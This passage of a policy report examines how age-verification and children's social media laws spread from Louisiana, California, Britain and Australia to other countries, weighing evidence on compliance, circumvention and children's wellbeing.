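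The two court cases had different results largely because the laws regulate different things. Louisiana and the states that followed it dealt with material that states could already keep from minors, and they required online the kind of age check already familiar in shops. California's law covered most services that children use, and its risk assessments required companies to judge whether lawful material was harmful. In a briefing on the bill, now in the US Justice Department's files, Kidron's charity, the 5Rights Foundation (2024), explained how it had adapted the British code to California's privacy legislation. But the main obstacle was free-speech law. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the code had never faced such a challenge in Britain.

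### Britain's own age checks

Britain also requires age checks for pornography, under the Online Safety Act 2023. This duty is separate from the design code. It has applied since January 2025 to sites that publish their own pornography, and since July 2025 to services where users post it. Unlike Louisiana's law, it has no one-third threshold, so a social network that allows pornography has to keep children from seeing it even if little of its content is pornographic. The same duty covers material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

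The age checks must be "highly effective" at establishing whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, judges this by four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can qualify:

- open banking
- matching a person to photo identification
- facial age estimation
- checks by mobile phone operators
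- credit card checks
- age estimation from an email address
- digital identity services

Ticking a box to say you are an adult does not qualify. A listed method can also fail to qualify if a site uses it badly. For example, facial age estimation is imprecise, so Ofcom expects sites to set a "challenge age" above 18 and ask anyone who looks younger than that for a second proof of age, much as shops ask young-looking customers for identification.

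The 32 services that Ofcom studied completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. These services were not a representative sample. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British visitors. About 90 per cent of the higher-traffic sites had checks, compared with 25 per cent or fewer of the lower-traffic ones. The checks are cheap, at a median of about six pence each, but sites that adopt them lose many of their visitors.

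Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8 per cent opened a pornography site, and half of those children opened only sites with age checks. Eighty-seven per cent of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check. But 47 per cent of the sites they visited had no checks. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub before the checks began and tried 25 different sites afterwards. Ofcom concluded that checks worked on individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users could move to sites without them.

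Children can also get round a check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country. The number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day rose from about 1.2 million before the duty took full effect to 2.2 million afterwards, although these figures do not separate children from adults. In a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds in March 2026, a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months. About one in five of those users, or five per cent of all the children surveyed, had used one to reach content meant for older people or features with age restrictions.

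This figure covers every kind of age-restricted content and leaves out children who got round checks without a VPN. Ofcom also warns that some children may not have admitted to using one. For pornography, VPNs may matter less than sites that don't check ages, which a child can usually find with a search engine.

### Did other governments follow the British duty?

The evidence that Britain influenced other governments is much weaker for its age-check duty than for its design code. Many of the obvious candidates passed their laws first. Louisiana and the first six states to follow it had all done so by June 2023, and the Online Safety Act became law later that year. Germany has had a comparable duty since 2002. The US Supreme Court's majority relied on American precedent and compared Texas's law with those of other states, not with Britain's.

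A better candidate is the European Commission, whose 2025 guidelines on protecting minors encourage effective age checks for pornography. Lueks and colleagues list the guidelines' criteria for these checks as accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Ofcom also uses the first three, and its fairness criterion is close to non-discrimination. The Commission may have borrowed from Ofcom, but the similarity could also come from a shared technical vocabulary. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) explains that international standards bodies have written their own frameworks for age assurance. Without a document in which the Commission credits Ofcom, this is convergence with a possible British influence.

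British regulators have also used American evidence. In its 2026 report, Ofcom cited American studies that found the same shift of users to sites without checks. The British government is drawing on its own experience too, and has asked Ofcom which checks could enforce its planned under-16 limit. Ofcom's results could help governments that have yet to legislate, but they came too late for nearly all of the 27 American states that already have.

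### Would these states have acted anyway?

Similar politics could explain much of the American pattern. Republicans controlled the legislatures of nearly all 27 states when those states passed their laws. Bills have stalled in Illinois and Hawaii, where Democrats dominate, and in Minnesota, where an attempt to revive one failed in a 67–67 House vote. This fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that party control has become the best predictor of which states adopt the same policies. Conservative states that were worried about pornography might well have required some kind of age check even without Louisiana's example.

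Partisanship does not fully explain the spread of these laws. Democrats in Louisiana and Texas supported them too, and only one legislator in each state voted against their state's law. Party control also cannot explain why legislatures chose the same awkward threshold, or why Arkansas defined a term it did not use. Shared politics probably determined which states were willing to act, and Louisiana's text shaped much of what they passed. The text may also have helped them act sooner, because a sponsor with a finished bill has less work and can point to a state that has already passed it.

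California, where Democrats control the legislature, is not among the 27 states, although it could have followed the same American example. Wicks's account and the British features of the bill make it unlikely that California would have written its design-code law without Kidron, though the state had its own interest in children's privacy and might have passed some other law to protect it. Kidron and her charity brought a foreign model to a sympathetic legislator and helped fit it to local law. States needed less help to adopt Louisiana's text because it was already written as an American state law.

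The evidence suggests that California emulated Britain, with some learning from how companies had responded there. The states that followed Louisiana clearly copied its law, but it is unclear why. The early ones may have learned that the law was popular, or simply emulated a state they resembled. There is little sign of competition in either case, since no state seems to have chosen these rules to attract or keep firms. No more powerful government imposed the rules, either. The only coercion, in the broad sense that includes blocking a policy, came from federal court orders against parts of California's law, and those judges were applying the Constitution rather than promoting a rival policy.

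## Australia's under-16 social media law

When Australia's parliament voted for an age limit of 16 in November 2024, it had no similar foreign law to copy or learn from. The idea came largely from Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, and state politicians, campaigners and rival parties turned it into national law within months.

### From a book to a bill

Australian politicians were already worried about children online. A parliamentary committee had found considerable evidence of harm in March 2022. Flew (2026), in *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle*, credits Haidt's book with turning a debate among psychologists into a popular cause. Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused a "great rewiring of childhood". Many academics dispute this claim, but it appealed to parents and teachers.

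By some accounts, the Australian campaign began when the wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read the book. A radio host, Michael Wipfli, then launched a campaign called 36 Months, named for the three years between 13, the platforms' usual minimum age, and 16. News Corp's Australian newspapers campaigned for the same limit, as did parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese supported 36 Months.

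In May 2024, Albanese and the state premiers agreed on a national ban but not on whether to set the age at 14 or 16. The next month the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a limit of 16 within 100 days of taking office. Flew thinks Albanese's Labor government acted partly because the opposition had taken up the issue so forcefully. Dutton probably made it harder for Labor to delay or to choose a lower age, but he cannot have given Labor the idea, because Albanese had already agreed to a ban.

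On 9 October 2024, the Australian Child Rights Taskforce published an open letter against a ban, signed by more than 100 Australian academics and 20 international experts. The Australian Human Rights Commission also opposed a blanket ban. A parliamentary committee on social media and a separate review of the Online Safety Act both recommended a digital duty of care, a form of safety-by-design duty. The committee's final report did not recommend a ban.

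Albanese announced a minimum age of 16 on 7 November, and parliament passed the bill 22 days later with the votes of both main parties. The public had 36 hours to comment on the draft. More than 15,000 submissions arrived, some automated and most opposed to the bill.

Very little of this is diffusion between national governments. Australia took a principle and an age from a book. Its states helped push the national government to act, much as American cities sometimes pushed their states to act on smoking. Labor and the opposition competed for voters, which doesn't count as competition between governments. No foreign government pressed Australia to pass the law.

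### What the law requires

Since 10 December 2025, "age-restricted" platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, lists ten services that eSafety believes the law covers: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Each company has to assess whether the law applies to it, and a court settles any disagreement with the regulator. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and games such as Roblox are exempt. The government had planned to exempt YouTube too, but changed its mind in July 2025.

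The law does not say how platforms must check ages. A government trial of the available tools concluded in August 2025 that no single method was enough. Before the age limit took effect, eSafety told companies that asking users to state their age would not be sufficient. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, summarise the duty as finding and deactivating children's existing accounts, stopping children from opening new ones, and dealing with attempts to get round the checks.

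A company that fails in this duty risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. The law restricts only accounts, so YouTube may still let a 14-year-old watch videos without logging in.

### Enforcement in the first year

The first official figure was encouraging. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), published on 16 January, reported that companies had removed 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. But the figure counts accounts rather than children, and a child could have accounts on several platforms or open a new one the next day.

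By 31 March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to the Shepparton News, the regulator found in its compliance update that platforms let users repeat a facial scan as often as they liked, so a child could keep trying until the software overestimated their age. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused the companies of "taking the mickey".

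In June the government proposed to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). The opposition and the Greens sent the bill to a Senate committee, which backed it in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). Wells announced on 20 October that the government would sue over the five services under investigation, as The News International (2026) reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*.

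On 3 November the High Court began a two-day hearing of two challenges to the law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the law infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit raises similar objections and argues that the site does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

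### How many children stayed on the platforms

Reuters' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026) reported that more than eight in ten children were still using social media. That figure counts any use, including watching videos without logging in, so it does not mean that over 80 per cent kept their accounts. It comes from eSafety's evaluation, first published on 31 July 2026, which surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April.

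| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used any covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Used TikTok | 35.8% | 34.6% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from YouTube, which nearly three-quarters of the children still used, though fewer than a quarter had an account there. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points overall, a modest drop for a law meant to bring it close to zero. Of the children who had an account before the law, about 70 per cent still had one.

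Most of the children who still had accounts had not needed a trick to keep them. eSafety asked these children why they still had accounts and let them choose more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 per cent that their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18 per cent that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all the children surveyed, said they had used a VPN. Children who haven't been asked to prove their age have no reason to try a VPN, so this low figure doesn't show that VPNs are ineffective or hard to use.

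Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* also emphasises the missing age checks, but it is a commentary on eSafety's data and does not independently confirm them.

An independent study by Barnes and colleagues, published in the BMJ on 24 June 2026, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 from just before the law took effect until about three months afterwards. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using covered platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Daily use of social media fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16.

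The researchers tested whether the law had affected social media use by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be alike in most respects, except that the law applies only to the younger group, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. The researchers found no clear evidence of such a jump.

But the test could have missed a fairly large effect. The researchers calculated that they would need about 450 participants for a good chance of detecting a 45-percentage-point gap in daily use. They also studied the age at which the law may well be weakest, since many 15-year-olds have classmates who are 16 and can use the platforms openly. BMJ Group adds that the sample came largely from one state, New South Wales, and that the adolescents reported their own behaviour.

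### Why compliance may fall

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, focuses on the influence of classmates. Its April 2026 version reports a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, conducted between 8 March and 6 April. In the previous week, 63.8 per cent of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a covered platform, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group without the law, about 73 per cent (63.8 / 87.1) of its would-be users were still using them and 27 per cent had complied.

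The 27 per cent compliance estimate depends on the comparison group. It may be too high, because younger teenagers might have used social media less even without the law. A comparison with Americans of the same age puts compliance at 35 per cent. The researchers also applied a stricter standard than the law does, counting any use of a covered platform as non-compliance.

A second survey, of 328 Australians aged 13 to 18 in April, asked what share of their peers would have to comply before they did so themselves. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 68 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues used the answers to work out where compliance might settle. Compliance is stable only when the share of teenagers willing to comply equals the share already complying. Fewer than 27 per cent were willing to comply when only 27 per cent of their peers did, so some of those who had left social media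 would return, giving others a reason to return too. Compliance would stop falling at about 15 per cent.

Teenagers' views of one another could make this worse. In the survey, 44 per cent thought teenagers who complied were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5 per cent thought they were more popular.

*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, reports that compliance fell from about 25 per cent to about 5 per cent two months later. The model correctly predicted the direction of the change but not the level of compliance, which is unsurprising, since people often misjudge how they would behave in a hypothetical situation. Bursztyn runs a company that makes "digital wellness" tools, in which Duckworth holds shares, and the April version discusses self-limiting apps as an alternative to bans. The company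 had no role in the research.

eSafety's evaluation offers a little evidence on the other side. The share of children who thought it true that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent in three months. If that belief keeps weakening, more teenagers may be willing to leave. Stronger age checks could also change the outcome, because the model assumes that teenagers can choose whether to comply, and a child whose accounts keep disappearing has less choice.

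A later survey gives no sign that enforcement had tightened much by July 2026. Researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 that month, and 105 of them had kept or created an account since the law took effect. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. JAMA Pediatrics published the study on 7 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

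### Are children better off?

There is much less evidence on whether the law is good for children than on whether they are complying with it. After three months, eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. When asked how the law had affected them, 65 per cent of children said it had had no impact, 20 per cent said the impact was negative and 12 per cent said it was positive.

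These results provide almost no evidence on whether leaving social media helps a child, because so few children left. About 13 per cent of the 803 children surveyed had an account before the law and none afterwards, but most of them went on using the platforms without one. Only 3 per cent, or roughly two dozen children, had given up both their accounts and the platforms. Even a large benefit to them would hardly have changed the average for the whole group. An editorial published with the BMJ study similarly argues that low compliance makes it hard to judge what a policy could achieve.

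Other surveys are more positive but rely on people's impressions. The Washington-based Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) commissioned surveys of around 2,000 Australian parents and children before and after the law took effect. Most reported benefits for children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts (FOSI, 2026). Bursztyn and colleagues found that teenagers who complied felt less pressure to check their phones and spent more quality time with family and friends, but also found it harder to keep up with friends and were bored more often. The teenagers who complied may already have differed from the rest, so the law did not necessarily cause these differences.

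The law may also have had side effects. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 41 to 52 per cent. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed the law had ended it. The survey had no comparison group outside Australia, and the first round took place near the end of the school year, so the season could explain some of the changes.

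Better evidence on mental health will take longer. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will survey young adolescents four times. eSafety will follow its full group of more than 4,000 families for two years, and the government must begin a review of the law within the same period.

### The government's defence

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the government responded to the July evaluation by comparing the law to a minimum drinking age. On this view, early compliance is the wrong measure of success. Few people would abolish the drinking age because some 16-year-olds get beer, and a legal limit can help parents say no and gradually change what people consider normal. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update* (2026) describes the law's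 purpose as giving children more time to develop digital skills and resilience, which a survey after three months could hardly measure.

The comparison is fair on timing, since attitudes to smoking took decades to change. But a drinking age works largely because shops and bars ask for identification, and half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had never asked. The government's move to double the fines and its threat to sue five platforms also suggest that it cares about early compliance.

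### Promoting the law abroad

Australia began to promote its law before it had any results. In September 2025, Albanese hosted an event about protecting children online at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. At that point Australia could offer other governments a finished statute, a specific minimum age and an example of cross-party agreement.

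It could offer evidence only later, and most of that evidence was about compliance:

| Published | Source | Period covered | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2026 | eSafety | First half of December 2025 | Platforms had removed access to 4.7 million accounts |
| 31 March 2026 | eSafety | First three months | Five platforms were under investigation |
| April 2026 | Bursztyn and colleagues | March–April 2026 | About a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds had complied |
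| 24 June 2026 | Barnes and colleagues | About three months after the start | No detectable effect on use at age 16 |
| 31 July 2026 | eSafety | March–April 2026 | Fewer children had accounts, and wellbeing was unchanged |
| 7 December 2026 | JAMA Pediatrics study, reported by Xinhua | July 2026 | Most 14- and 15-year-olds surveyed still had an account |

A government that committed to an age limit before the end of March 2026 could have learned from Australia that such a law could pass and that companies would remove accounts on a large scale. A government that committed in July or later could also have seen published evidence that many children stayed on the platforms, and learned from Australia's mistakes in enforcement. It could also have seen that the law had kept its political appeal, since about 68 per cent of parents in eSafety's surveys supported it both before it took effect and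 three months afterwards. No government that acted in 2026 could have learned from Australia that an age limit makes children healthier or safer.

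## Countries that copied, changed or refused the Australian law

Many governments committed to an age limit before Australia had published much about how its own was working. The timing and design of their limits help show which governments learned from Australia, which emulated it and which might have acted without its example.

### Counting the followers

In *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*, published by Hürriyet Daily News in July 2026, the news agency AFP counted five countries with social media age restrictions in force: Australia, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Malaysia. Four days later, The Policymaker's *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions* (2026) added Vietnam for a total of six, and The Guardian's *Six countries have implemented social media age restriction policies* maps the same six. By October, Perrino counted seven.

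Perrino's longer list of eleven also includes countries that have passed a restriction but not yet applied it. It adds Egypt, Gabon, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Britain to the six. The British and Emirati bans will not start until 2027, so any country among his seven that is not one of the six must be Egypt, Gabon or Türkiye.

All these totals mix different kinds of law. Brazil lets under-16s keep their accounts if they link them to a guardian. China limits minors' time online. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027, although AFP and The Policymaker listed it in July as a country that had acted. Of AFP's five countries, only Australia and Indonesia had an age-limit law in effect. Vietnam is hard to classify because The Guardian and The Policymaker list it without describing its rules and AFP leaves it out.

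Counts of the countries considering a restriction vary even more. AFP's total of "more than 20" includes the five that had already acted, while The Policymaker gives at least 24 on top of its six. Perrino's figure of more than 60 covers any formal exploration worldwide, and he had help from Internet Society colleagues in more than 30 countries. The difference between the July and October counts therefore doesn't mean that the number of interested governments tripled in three months. Many of the proposals Perrino counted are unlikely to pass because they lack the support of the ruling party or a political majority.

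### Britain changes its mind

Of the countries that followed Australia, Britain is the best documented. Its government ran a public consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, from 2 March to 26 May 2026. It drew 116,211 responses, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world consultation response totals*. About 29 per cent were campaign responses, such as template emails organised by campaign groups. Anyone could fill in the main surveys, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented.

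Nine in ten parents who responded wanted a ban. In a separate representative survey, which is a better guide to what British parents as a whole thought, three-quarters of parents supported one.

The Policymaker reports that 19 per cent of young people favoured restrictions, while the UK government's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* says that two-thirds wanted to keep under-16s off at least some platforms. Both figures could be right if many teenagers want younger children kept off certain apps but oppose a general ban.

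Until shortly before the decision, the British government seemed unlikely to copy Australia. In Hansard's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026), the Conservative spokeswoman said that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said six months earlier that he personally opposed a ban, and that he had told his MPs three times to vote against one. Just after the consultation closed, City AM's *Starmer prepares child social media curbs as pressure mounts on addictive apps* reported that ministers were expected to restrict features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay instead.

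On 15 June, Starmer announced a social media ban for under-16s. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that Britain planned to use "the same model as Australia" (*Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*). She also promised measures that Australia's age limit doesn't include, which would stop under-16s from livestreaming themselves on any platform and stop strangers from contacting them, even in games. Kendall called the package "Australia plus plus", and The Policymaker calls it "Australia-plus".

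The opposition parties attributed Starmer's change of mind to a by-election in Makerfield three days later, and the Liberal Democrats also mentioned a threatened rebellion by Labour MPs. Kendall cited the consultation and bereaved parents who had asked the government to hurry. These explanations all concern British voters and MPs, and none depends on anything that had happened in Australia since December.

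### What ministers knew on 15 June

The British government had tried to find out how the Australian law was working. The two countries had signed an agreement in February 2024 to share lessons on online safety, as a minister told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee arranged to hear from Australia about the law's first few months. In late May the online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, flew out to meet the Australian regulator and young Australians, according to the UK government's *Online Safety minister travels to Australia to learn key findings*.

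Narayan had few results to bring back from his trip. The regulator's second compliance update, published on 31 March, added 310,000 removed accounts to the 4.7 million reported in January, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*. It also exposed weak age checks. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated in April that only about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. Around the time of the trip, the head of eSafety told Australian senators that she had seen "some improvements" but had not yet determined whether the platforms were meeting their legal duty, as AAP's *Jury out on child ban compliance by social media giants* reported.

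The more substantial evidence came too late to inform the British announcement. The BMJ study appeared nine days afterwards, and eSafety's first evaluation more than six weeks afterwards.

A panel of academics advising the government may have seen some of that evaluation early. The minutes of its 5 May meeting, in the UK government's *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026), mention initial findings that fewer young Australians reported having accounts. These findings closely resemble a result that eSafety did not publish until 31 July. The panel was unsure whether the law had caused the change, noted concerns about compliance, and warned against drawing premature conclusions.

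Ministers did use the evidence on compliance. Kendall conceded that "many children will try and succeed in getting around a ban", and her main remedy was stricter age checks. She asked Ofcom to propose methods that could reliably show whether someone was over 16. The government presented this as the lesson from Australia. In an exchange published in Lewis's *DSIT* (2026), the Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked about reports, "admittedly according to AI", that 61 per cent of young Australians were evading the restrictions. Kendall didn't dispute the figure, but replied that Australia lacked the highly effective checks that Britain already had, and that some children would get round those too.

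The decision to have a ban at all is harder to trace to Australian evidence. No results on children's health had been published, and members of the expert panel who met on 5 June found "no clear evidence for a single optimal threshold" of age. The choice of 16 must have had another source, most obviously Australia, although Haidt had proposed the same age and British campaigners were already asking for it.

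Kendall argued instead that a ban would change social norms. She told Lewis that it was largely about eight-, nine- and ten-year-olds, who would grow up expecting to wait until 16. She may be right, but nobody will be able to test the argument for years, and evidence that 15-year-olds evade the rules can hardly count against it. Her department, DSIT, seems to have regarded the effect on mental health as an open question. In its full response to the consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), it welcomed plans by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, to fund studies of the ban with tens of thousands of British teenagers.

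The Liberal Democrats complained that the government had failed to learn from abroad. They thought the Australian law was badly designed, describing Australia as playing "whack-a-mole" with individual platforms, and favoured rules based on how harmful each service was. Kendall answered that the lesson was stricter checks. The government had looked at the same few months in Australia and concluded that enforcement was too weak.

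### From announcement to regulations

The British ban is not yet law. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 allows ministers to impose restrictions through regulations, without a new Act. The government laid those regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, with a start date of 26 May 2027. Both Houses still have to approve them, and Ofcom is due to identify the large services they cover by 7 May, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). Parliament is expected to agree, according to Smalley's *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (2026). Perrino was therefore a little early in including Britain among the countries that had "passed or implemented" a restriction by October.

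The regulations apply to services that let users see one another's content and have either an endless feed or a combination of other persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, with prominent ways to interact. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the culture department, names eleven services the government expects them to cover. Nine of them are on Australia's list of ten. Britain leaves out Kick, a livestreaming site, and adds Discord and Pinterest. The overlap is only limited evidence of copying, because any government restricting the most popular platforms would name most of the same companies. Kendall's statement that Britain was using the Australian model is much better evidence.

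Some of the additions address problems that had appeared in Australia. The government plans further regulations by May 2027 to stop companies from offering features such as endless feeds to people without an account. Many Australian children still watch YouTube without an account, which would be a good reason for the plan, though the press release doesn't mention them.

Age checks may also be less intrusive for adults than they sound. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) explains that many adults won't need a new check, for example if their account is more than 16 years old or linked to a credit card.

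The fact sheet still described the plan as the Australian model in September, after the BMJ study and eSafety's evaluation had appeared. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister by December, kept the ban. The disappointing results from Australia seem to have influenced how Britain intends to enforce its age limit, but had no visible effect on whether it wants one. A government that treats every report of evasion as a reason for tougher checks learns about enforcement without testing whether the age limit is worth having.

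### Different laws under the same age limit

Outside Europe, countries have adopted Australia's age threshold of 16 more often than the rest of its design. The table compares five sets of rules. The details for Indonesia and Brazil, and most of those for Malaysia, come from an Associated Press summary in ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026). A dash means the summary doesn't cover that point.

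| Country | Rule for under-16s | Services | Age check | Role of parents | Maximum penalty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts | Ten, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram | Companies choose, but asking users their age is not enough | Cannot consent for a child | A$49.5 million (US$35 million) |
| Britain, from May 2027 if approved | No accounts | Eleven expected, including Discord and Pinterest | "Highly effective" methods, on Ofcom's advice | Not liable if a child breaks the rules | 10% of worldwide revenue under the existing Online Safety Act |
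| Malaysia, postponed to January 2027 | No new accounts | Platforms with at least 8 million users in the country | Government identity documents | – | 10 million ringgit (US$2.5 million) |
| Indonesia | No accounts | Platforms considered risky, including YouTube, TikTok and Roblox | – | – | – |
| Brazil | Accounts linked to a guardian | Social media | More than the user's own word | Supervise the child's account | – |

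Malaysia made the boldest change. Australia lets companies choose their own age checks, but Malaysia told them to check government identity documents, which should be far more accurate. The companies declined. According to Perrino, they reportedly called the requirements unworkable and objected that handling so many documents would put users' data at risk. The government then quietly postponed the ban until January 2027.

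Their concern about data is reasonable, since a stolen store of identity documents can do lasting damage. But the companies also had little to lose by refusing. Malaysia's maximum fine is about a fourteenth of Australia's, while British law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $5 billion in Britain and $2.5 million in Malaysia. Britain has also avoided prescribing a single method. If Malaysia begins its ban in January with the same document rule, the companies' response should help show whether they were bargaining or meant what they said.

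Indonesia's law is closer to Australia's in that it bars under-16s from having accounts, but Indonesia made its own judgement about which services endanger children. The government justified the law by citing the risks of addiction, pornography, scams and cyberbullying, and chose which services to cover on that basis. Six of the eight platforms that the Associated Press names are also on Australia's list. The other two are Bigo Live, a livestreaming app, and Roblox, a gaming platform that Australia exempts.

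Brazil's law has much less in common with Australia's. In effect since March 2026, it lets under-16s use social media but requires a guardian's supervision. It also bans addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, so it is partly a safety-by-design law. The shared age of 16 alone is not a good reason to count Brazil as a follower.

Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates chose 15 instead. Türkiye's parliament passed its law in April 2026, and the Emirates announced theirs in June.

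China can't have copied Australia, because its restrictions came first. It introduced time limits and curfews for minors playing online games in 2019, and extended similar restrictions to social media and streaming in 2023. Britain's plans now resemble China's rules more than Australia's in one respect, because social media services will have to close to 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6am unless the teenagers change the setting. The idea could plausibly have come from Britain's own pilot schemes, which ministers ran to find ways of helping teenagers manage their time online. Kendall's June statement mentions Australia repeatedly but doesn't mention China. However, a British minister would have little reason to credit China even if it had influenced the curfew, which is a weakness of using politicians' speeches to trace influence.

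### Countries that refused

Mexico, South Africa and Estonia have rejected a full ban. Perrino describes them as part of a growing group and gives technical limitations, legal restrictions and social values as general reasons for such decisions.

These reasons would point to different mechanisms. A government that doubts the technology may have learned from Australia, where age checks failed on a large scale, or it may equally have listened to its own engineers. Legal restrictions, such as a constitutional right to information, would have been an obstacle whatever happened in Australia. Social values are the most interesting reason for a theory of emulation, because they suggest that a government did not see Australia as a country it should resemble on this subject.

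Perrino gives reasons for the group as a whole, which don't show which one mattered most in Mexico or South Africa. Only dated statements from the two governments could show that. A refusal after March 2026 that cited Australian children getting around the rules would be a clear case of learning. An earlier refusal could still be a case of diffusion, but it could not be based on the law's results.

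Mexico and South Africa refused a ban even though their children use many of the same platforms as Australian children and both governments had Australia's example to follow. Whatever their reasons, their refusals show that the pressures that pushed other governments towards a ban were not enough to decide the matter by themselves.

### What the dates can settle

Indonesia's and Brazil's rules both took effect within four months of Australia's. Both countries must have made their decisions earlier, when they had at most Australia's passed law and, from January, a count of removed accounts to go on, which wasn't enough to tell even how many children had left the platforms.

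Some politicians wanted to commit even earlier. Denmark's government announced in October 2025, two months before the Australian law took effect, that it would propose a ban for under-15s. In New Zealand, a parliamentary inquiry published an interim report around the time Australia's law began. RNZ (2025) reported that the ACT party called the report's recommendations premature and said that some parties seemed to be moving towards a "predetermined solution". ACT wanted New Zealand to wait and learn from Australia, as a government would if it based its decision on another country's results.

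Britain decided later, with more information. It copied the age limit and learned from Australia about enforcement, but domestic politics also influenced the decision considerably. Australia had shown that a ban could be popular, though British ministers could have learned that from their own surveys.

A government that decides late can still have poor information, because results can lose accuracy as people repeat them. Perrino writes that more than 80 per cent of Australian under-16s "continued to use social media accounts", citing eSafety and the BMJ study. eSafety's figure covers any use, with or without an account, so a minister who relied on Perrino's wording would miss the modest fall in account ownership.

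None of these countries appears to have set its rules to attract or keep technology firms, so there is little sign of competition. The closest case to coercion is Malaysia, where a group of foreign companies delayed the start of the age limit but did not make the country abandon it. This counts as close to coercion only if such a group can be considered the more powerful body.

The remaining explanation is that these governments had the same problem and reached similar answers independently. This is quite plausible for Brazil, whose law has little of Australia's design, and somewhat plausible for Indonesia, whose list of dangers covers things that parents anywhere might worry about. In Britain, 113,000 parents had signed a petition by the campaign Smartphone Free Childhood, and bereaved families had been lobbying MPs, so Britain would very probably have passed some new restriction in 2026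 or 2027 whatever Australia had done.

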